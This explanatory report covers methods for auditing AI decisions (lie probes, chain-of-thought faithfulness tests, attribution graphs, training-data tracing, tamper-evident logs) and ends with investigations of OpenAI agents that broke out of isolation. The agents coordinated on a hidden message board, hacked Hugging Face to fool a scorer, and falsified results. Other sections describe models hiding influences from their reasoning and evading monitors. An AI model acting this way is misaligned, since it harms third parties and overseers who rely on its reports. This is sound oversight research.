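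Results differed widely from the averages for individual models. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with access to one layer scored 0.98, while 3,000 without it scored 0.88. For Gemma, the two options tied at 0.93. For Mistral, the larger set of transcripts scored higher, at 0.88 against 0.85. An auditor negotiating access to a new model wouldn't know in advance which of these it resembles. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. That seems sensible, but regulators don't yet have a table showing how much of one makes up for less of another.

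#### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Real auditors rarely know what sort of lie to expect, so Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on three kinds of lie that were absent from the probes' training data. In the first, the model falsely denied knowing an answer after a user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question from such a user. In the third, it described its character as the opposite of what it usually claimed. With full access and the most data, the average score dropped from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

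More access still usually helped. For Qwen's false denials of knowledge, going from text alone to full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87. But on the multiple-choice lies, more access sometimes lowered the score. Adding all the hidden layers to word probabilities reduced the probe's score from 0.57 to 0.49, no better than chance, for Llama and from 0.56 to 0.47 for Mistral.

The researchers' likely explanation is overfitting, in which a detector learns details of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere. The summary of word probabilities has only eight numbers, which describe things like the model's confidence and mean much the same for any kind of lie. A hidden layer gives the probe 256 numbers, many of which may reflect one particular situation. The training lies all followed an instruction to deceive, so the probe may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction rather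 than the lie itself. The multiple-choice lies followed no such instruction. With full access, the average on new lies also fell from 0.70 with 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000, presumably because more data let the probe fit the training lies more closely.

Anyone who relies on such a detector should therefore ask what kinds of lies its makers tested it on. A company could truthfully report a score of 0.99 for a detector that would miss most of the lies an auditor is worried about.

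### From simulated audits to a refused claim

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers that take five numbers as input, and nobody knows whether the results hold for large language models. The lie-detection task used large open-weight models, but most disputes over access concern closed ones. The planted faults and instructed lies in these studies are also easier to score than real misbehaviour, because the researchers know the right answer.

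The probes were trained on examples that researchers had already labelled as lies or honest replies, but an auditor arriving at a company has no such labels. Collecting 3,000 reliable ones could be harder than negotiating access to a hidden layer. The scores are a lower bound, though, because a better-designed probe might score higher with the same resources. A human auditor would also choose which questions to ask, which the probes couldn't do.

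None of the three tasks gave the auditor documents, logs or conversations with staff, although Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to documents and logs. The lack of these sources is the largest gap for the water-damage claim. The experiments measure whether an auditor can detect a property of a model, or sort many replies into honest and dishonest ones. The claimant wants to know the reason for the refusal in one letter, and a detector with an excellent average score can still be wrong about that letter.

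Of these studies, Karvonen and colleagues' is the closest to the claimant's question. Its most useful method was to change one thing and run the case again. The log and the exact versions that ran make such reruns possible, so an investigator with limited bargaining power should probably ask for those first, then ask for activations if the reruns leave the cause in doubt.

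## Tests of whether explanations and logs show what really happened

An investigator who wants to rerun a disputed case needs a trace of the original run. The trace that looks most informative is often the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. The investigator may also have a map of the model's internal computation, a list of training documents that resemble its output, and a log of what the system did. Researchers have tested such traces mostly by creating cases where they know the cause, or by changing something and running the model again. No trace has fully accounted for a decision, but they fail in different ways, so an investigator can use one to check another.

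### Chains of thought

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece becomes input for the next, so the text can shape the answer. But the network also does a lot of computation for every word, and that computation need not appear in the text. Developers mostly reward these models for reaching right answers, not for accurately describing how they reached them.

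#### The planted-hint test

Researchers rarely know the true cause of an answer, so they supply one. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Their test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor chose it.
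3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

When a hint in the prompt changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out for brevity. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

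Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

The rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the AI judge that scored the reasoning accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. On the same cases, a second automated method gave an average of 82.6% across all 12 models, compared with 69.7% from the AI judge. A single faithfulness figure in a system card therefore means little without details of the test that produced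 it, though comparisons between models within one study are more useful.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged one that came from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. This should concern anyone who reads an insurance agent's reasoning, because a note on file that an earlier draft refused the claim looks a lot like the hint that models were least likely to acknowledge.

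Training models to reason seems to make their explanations more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

#### What the hint test misses

Hint tests examine only the influences that researchers plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. It used pairs of questions that can't both have the same answer, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason did this less often, but their reasoning wasn't always faithful either.

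Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test catches them all:

- **Rationalisation after the fact.** The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Hint tests look for this.
- **Scaffolding.** The model needs to write something in order to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by cutting or altering the reasoning and checking whether performance drops as expected.
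- **Hidden encoding.** The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. Researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the wording mattered.

Researchers have cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that how much the reasoning affects the answer varies a good deal by task. So even if a model's written reasoning is a faithful account of how it does arithmetic, an investigator can't assume the same when it interprets a policy.

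Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests. They want developers to publish a full set for each major release, with results from before and after the final stages of training, so outsiders can see whether that training made the reasoning less faithful.

#### The newest models

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, warns that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

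凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research into unwritten reasoning, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, a short and innocent chain of thought gives an investigator much less evidence of what else the model considered.

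AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over very long texts. In simulated tests, recent models got past monitors more often than earlier ones, but the institute still considers monitoring useful.

Developers describe a similar but not uniform trend. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and Google said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessors. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. Journalists have reported that GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see the relevant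 details of a model's architecture as well as its reasoning, so they can check whether it still needs to write its reasoning down.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful evidence. A chain of thought that mentions a plan to break a rule is a good reason to investigate, even if it leaves out half the causes of the agent's behavior. But an agent's failure to mention a risk score doesn't prove that the score played no part in a refusal.

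#### When outsiders see only a summary

Several leading developers withhold the raw chain of thought and show customers a summary, typically written by another model. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the original: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

If a summary of the model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint, an outsider can't tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summary omitted it. Outsiders also can't run the cutting and rewording tests on the summary, because the model never used that text. Developers can publish their own test results without releasing the reasoning, but then others can't reproduce them.

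Young's results suggest that what users read can leave out much of a model's reasoning. A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the answers. Keywords are a crude measure, since a response can include the hint without stating that the model relied on it, and a final answer isn't the same thing as a summary. But the gap appeared in all 12 models. The water-damage claimant, who sees only a letter, has even less information than someone with a summary.

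Even raw reasoning text may need interpreting. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published reasoning from a case of misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language interpretations" alongside the originals. Readers depend on the company's interpretations, although they can compare them with the originals.

### Tracing computation through activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can study its computation without relying on the model's own explanation. The best-known method is the attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one response. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) used attribution graphs to study the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

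#### Building a graph for 36 + 59

A model's raw activations are just long lists of numbers, so researchers first need units that people can interpret. They build the graph in stages:

1. They train a second network to reproduce what part of the original computes, using "features", which are patterns that often match a recognisable concept. Only a few features are active at once.
2. They give the original model "36+59=" and record which features become active. Some respond to numbers close to 36 or 59, and others to numbers ending in 6 or 9.
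3. They correct the second network for this prompt. They copy the original model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier words to draw on, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to capture.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. With attention held fixed, these contributions simply add up.
5. They remove weak links and group similar features by hand.

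In the resulting graph, the path that estimates the sum leads to a feature for sums near 92. The path for the last digit combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into a feature for sums ending in 5, and only 95 fits both features. Neither path matches the model's explanation that it carried the 1.

#### Checking the graph by changing the model

This kind of graph is a hypothesis, because the second network may reach the same answer as the original through different steps. The researchers test it by changing features inside the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as predicted. In the sum, replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9" should change the last digit from 5 to 8 while keeping the total near 92. If the answer didn't change, or became nonsense, the graph would be wrong or incomplete.

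These checks are necessary because interpretability methods can find patterns that mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper points out that several popular methods, even some that test causes, can produce plausible explanations for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. It recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting the uncertainty. For an attribution graph, one sensible comparison is to suppress randomly chosen features of similar strength. If that changes the answer just as much, the original intervention is weak evidence for the explanation.

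#### How much a graph covers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and the published examples are mostly successes. Understanding one graph took a person a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. The companion paper, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), developed and checked the method on a smaller, 18-layer model. Without corrections for a particular prompt, the replacement network predicted the same next word as the original model about half the time.

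Copying the original model's attention also leaves a large gap, because the graph can then show what the model did with the information it picked out, but not why it picked out that information. In the insurance case, the whole dispute may be about why the agent drew on the exclusion clause and not the plumber's report.

#### Whether single neurons are readable

Researchers train a second network partly because they long thought a model's own neurons, its individual computing units, were too hard to study because a single neuron might respond to several apparently unrelated things. Several groups argued in 2026 that this view was too pessimistic.

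In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and only about 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Cammarata argues that apparently unrelated jobs are usually offshoots of one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what counts as a single job.

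*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's research blog, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron helps produce the word "John" for two unrelated questions, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The researchers tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so a single neuron usually doesn't store a fact.

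Two other results bear on how well neurons would work for tracing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as circuits made of learned features, so researchers could avoid using a second network to learn features and the errors it introduces. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested short written descriptions of neurons. A judge model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject.

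The main difficulty in tracing a model's computation may now be the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main group of neurons they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Even a small remaining share can include many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

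Even if every neuron had a clear label, an investigator studying a refusal letter of perhaps 300 words would need a way to find the few neurons that turned the draft from payment to refusal. The labels would help the investigator phrase a hypothesis, and they already have some use in auditing. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately retrained models. Explaining one ordinary decision in a long document is harder, because there may be no unusual training to uncover.

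### Tracing outputs to training data

Activations might show how a model computed an answer, but not where it learned to do so. To trace where it learned this, researchers look for links between an output and the training documents. Some tools find documents that contain the same text as the output, while others estimate which documents changed the model's behaviour.

#### Finding matching text

OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues released in 2025, is the best-known matching tool. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data. The tool searches trillions of words of that data for the longest passages that also appear word for word in the model's response. It keeps the more distinctive passages and drops phrases such as "on the other hand", which almost any document could contain. It then retrieves documents that include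 the remaining passages and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole response. The whole process takes a few seconds.

Anyone can verify the match by opening the document and reading the passage. The match means the text was in the training data, which could settle a dispute about copying or show where a false claim may have come from. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output.

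A match between a model's output and a training document is weak evidence that the document influenced the output. A standard insurance phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and removing any one of them would probably change nothing. The model may also have copied the phrase from its prompt, which for the claims agent includes the policy. And the document that mattered most may share no wording with the output, since a model can learn a general habit from examples on other subjects. The absence of a match is therefore equally weak evidence that the training data played no part.

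#### Estimating influence

Influence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A document influenced an output if training without it, or with less of it, would have made that output more or less likely. The direct test is to remove the document, train the model again and compare. This is practical for small models but far too expensive to repeat for every document used to train a large one, so researchers use an approximation called an influence function:

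influence of a document ≈ g(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g(output) is the direction to change the model's weights to make the output more likely, and g(document) is the same for the document. H describes the curvature of the training error, meaning how quickly the error grows as the weights move in different directions. The document gets a high positive score if learning it moves the weights in roughly the direction that makes the output more likely.

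In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied a version of this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They examined a response in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. For a small model, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the response but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. For the largest model, the most influential passages involved related themes such as survival. A search for matching text would probably have missed many of these.

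*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of tracing facts that a model had produced back to a training set of more than 160 billion tokens. An ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the paper's influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. The best citation for an answer is therefore not necessarily what led the model to give it.

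Influence scores are estimates too. They describe the effect of a small change to a finished model, while retraining could diverge from the start. Influence may also be spread over a great many documents, each with a slight effect, so the ten highest-scoring ones would be a poor guide to the cause. Calculating the scores requires the model's weights and training data, which few people outside the developer have.

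### Event logs

A log records events and their order, not the reasons for them. Even an entry that states a reason, such as "refused under clause 14", shows only what the system wrote, so it needs the same tests as any other explanation.

The evidential value of a log depends on whether it is complete and whether anyone could have changed it.

#### Whether the log is complete

How a system collects its log matters more than how much it collects. If the agent writes its own log, the log contains the agent's account of its actions. The browsing agent wrote its own log, which listed three items in an order when the browser showed two. It is better to send every tool call through separate software that records the request and the reply. The agent then can't leave an action out, as long as it has no other way to reach the tool.

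Investigators also need to be able to tell when something is missing from a log. If entries are numbered consecutively, a gap shows that one was deleted. Recording the start and end of each action shows which actions never finished. The log should also include failed and blocked attempts, because an agent that tried to refer a claim to a specialist and got an error behaved very differently from one that never tried. Companies sometimes keep only a sample of events to save storage, which is fine for measuring speed but useless for investigating a disputed claim that falls outside the sample.

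To test whether a log is complete, an auditor can put dummy claims through the system, perform a known list of actions and check that each one appears in the log. The auditor can also compare records held by different organisations. If the scoring supplier's records show two requests for the water-damage claim and the insurer's log shows one, somebody has to explain the extra request. This comparison only works if the organisations' clocks agree closely enough and the entries share a case number.

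#### Whether anyone could have changed it

The simplest protection is storage that lets software add entries but not edit or delete them, under the control of someone other than the people and agents whose actions it records. A hash chain makes changes easier to detect, because each entry includes the hash, or fingerprint, of the one before:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(contents of entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

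If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and updating the stored fingerprint breaks the link to entry 42. An insurer with full control of the system could still recalculate the whole chain or cut off its end. But if it regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as a timestamping service, a later rewrite would conflict with a fingerprint that the insurer can't change. The outside party learns nothing about the claims, because nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the contents.

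A tree of fingerprints works in a similar way and lets someone verify one entry without seeing the rest. Public registers of website security certificates already use this technique. An insurer could use it to prove to a claimant that an entry has not been changed, without exposing other people's claims.

These methods prove only that nobody changed an entry after a certain time. An entry that was false from the start will still have a valid fingerprint. If the scoring model received the wrong building type, the chain will preserve that mistake. If a clerk approved the draft under a colleague's login, the approval will remain recorded under the colleague's name.

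### What each trace would establish about the refusal

Suppose the investigator of the water-damage claim could obtain all four kinds of trace. According to the agent's chain of thought, clause 14 applies because the plumber's report describes a gradual leak. The risk score does not appear in the chain of thought.

| Trace | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Which argument the agent wrote before it drafted the refusal | Whether that argument led to the refusal, and whether the score did |
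| Attribution graph | If interventions confirm it, part of the route from the score or the clause to a particular word in the draft | Why the agent attended to one document over another, and most of the rest of the letter |
| Training-data match | That wording in the letter also appears in the training data | Whether those documents affected the decision |
| Influence estimate | Which documents probably made this wording, or a strict reading of exclusions, more likely | How reliable the estimate is, and how far later training changed the tendency |
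| Event log | Which versions ran, what they received and returned, and who approved the draft and when | Why the agent refused, and what the clerk thought |

For this claim, the log and the chain of thought are probably the most useful combination. The log supplies the versions and inputs for a rerun, so the investigator can run a version of the planted-hint test on the real case, with the risk score as the hint. If lowering the score usually turns the draft into an approval, and the reasoning behind the original refusals still cites only clause 14, that is good evidence that the written reason is incomplete. One rerun isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Twenty runs with each score would give a much better idea of how much the score matters.

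Changing one input can also have more than one effect. A lower score might lead the agent to run a different search and find a different clause, so the investigator should compare the logs of the reruns as well as their results. If the retrieved text changed too, the investigator should then hold that text fixed and vary the score again.

An attribution graph would be worth the effort if the reruns gave mixed results, or if the insurer wanted to know why the model follows the score so closely. For most household claims, that effort would be hard to justify. The insurer could also reach a fair decision without tracing anything to the training data, since the claimant needs to know whether the leak is covered, and a second clerk can work that out from the policy and the plumber's report.

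## Case reports from investigators who obtained the records

A few investigators have obtained the kinds of records that the water-damage claimant would need. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reconstructed how OpenAI's agents came to attack another company. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Journalists in the Netherlands had earlier examined in detail two models that cities built to detect welfare fraud. The records differed greatly, and so did the questions the investigators could answer.

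### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, on tens of thousands of agents at once. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

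#### What they asked for and what they got

The two sides settled on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend any of them for the public?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
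7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. Three other topics from METR's proposal were out of scope: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

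The records arrived in stages.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the investigators made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | They could not draw confident conclusions, partly because the full board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | More time with the same records, and answers from staff | The transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
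| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already supplied, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board | The transcripts now covered the vast majority of the activity |

The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. Many were millions of tokens long. The 1.2 million board entries came to just over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of fragments. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

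#### Tracing a message to its writer and readers

Most board messages made little sense on their own. They were strings of capitals and abbreviations, addressed to agents under names the agents had invented. To understand a message, the investigators needed to know what its writer had been doing and how its readers reacted.

The investigators had an AI model go through every transcript in sections. In each section, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on. The model also summarised each message's context and noted any unique identifiers, so the investigators could match a message written in one transcript to the same message read in another. These matches could reveal that a cryptic line was an assignment that one agent gave, a second accepted and a third carried out. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine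 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

Working out the order of events took more effort, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators used moments when an agent saw a clock and estimated the times in between. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds. But estimates near the start or end of a transcript could be off by hours, so claims about which agent did something first are less certain than the rest of the chronology.

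#### Testing whether the records were complete

To find out what was missing from the transcripts, the investigators also picked 100 board messages at random, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

They first tried this on the second visit, with about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the search found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them the broader set.

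On the third visit, the search traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. It traced six more only to an agent, mostly because the transcript stopped early or a system reset had wiped part of it, and found no writer for the last one. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that its records capture a bit over 90%.

With one miss in a hundred, the true share could still be as low as about 95%, so "well over" is only a best estimate. The test also can't detect agents that communicated only through other channels, though the investigators' scans suggested that these channels carried little of the traffic. It is still a good test, and an auditor could use it on the insurer by collecting a random sample of refusal letters from customers and looking for each one in the insurer's log.

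#### What the records revealed

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most valuable finding is the agents' motive. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained an answer the wrong way, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the attack as essentially an effort to steal the answers to a test, but the transcripts indicate that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. An investigator who had only a log of which servers the agents reached would probably have come to the same simpler,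 wrong explanation.

The records also show how the agents came to look for a way to cheat. Their instructions told them to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this to be impossible, but they estimate that it is for 30–40% of the programs in the test. Once agents reached the board, they also received requests from other agents and may have taken these for instructions. Anyone who asks what instructions an agent had may therefore need to look beyond the text people wrote for it.

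Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the "task [was] impossible, peers doing it". The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

#### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators couldn't rerun the events because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This meant the investigators couldn't test whether the same agents would have behaved well with solvable tasks or without the board. Their account of motive depends on what the agents wrote and did, and a chain of thought can leave out causes of an agent's behavior. In this case, the agents' actions support what they wrote, since agents that already had the answers kept attacking.

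The investigators could not have read the transcripts by hand in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One AI analyst missed a large amount of the data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

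In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified the recorded result of at least one action. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, and the falsification seemed intended to deceive the scorer, not people. But an earlier scan for deception had missed the falsification entirely, and the later one missed at least one agent known to have done it. The agents had also discussed their methods openly on the board, a clue that more discreet agents would not have left. In October, METR argued that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as critical to security.

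OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version contained over 100 raw excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as such. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

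#### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It covers a longer period, from May to late July, and addresses what the company noticed and when, which the outsiders had agreed not to examine.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
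| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic caused an outage. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights, took the server offline and tightened its restrictions |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July | Another alert led to a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The table partly shows who approved what, but identifies people only by job. The report attributes the 27 June decision to "on-call response staff" and adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the board's significance at the time.

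Hugging Face and OpenAI solved the case by comparing records. Hugging Face had announced a breach on 16 July without naming OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

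According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also reported that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods, which may have reinforced the habit. This is the best available evidence on why the agents behaved as they did, but it comes only from OpenAI. The outside investigators did not see the company's report before publication and did not check its claims.

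Each account has gaps that the other partly fills. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents, while the investigators at least summarise the instructions. Forlini also finds OpenAI's report less technical than the one from Hugging Face, which includes code and evidence from its systems.

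No disclosure law required any of this in California. According to Mission Local, a state official said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Most of that law's definitions require death, injury or enormous damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that the incident fell outside the state's enforcement rules. Other authorities may yet obtain more, since a subpoena doesn't depend on the company agreeing to dates and questions. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

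#### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics objected to calling the inquiry independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions and kept the right to redact, and it could decline to invite the same people next time. Some critics thought METR should have withdrawn, or at least protested loudly, when it could not examine the earlier period in which agents first learned to coordinate. Others wanted investigators like those who examine air accidents, who have legal powers and don't need an airline's permission.

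The investigators concede part of this in a footnote. They were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, and think the inquiry sets a strong precedent.

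The critics are right that this falls well short of what "independent" means in aviation. But the investigators measured how much was missing from the first transcripts OpenAI gave them, described the problem in their drafts and got a much better set. The pressure they describe seems more likely to affect the report's tone and omissions than its count of traced messages. The report is therefore fairly strong evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not that OpenAI handled the incident well, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that question.

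### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR traced a different kind of decision, Anthropic's judgment about its own risk. Anthropic's published risk reports include its rating of the danger that AI could speed up AI research, making models dangerous faster than people can prepare for them. METR examined the evidence behind that rating.

The disagreement began with Anthropic's report of February 2026, which relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether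 Anthropic was right to leave it out.

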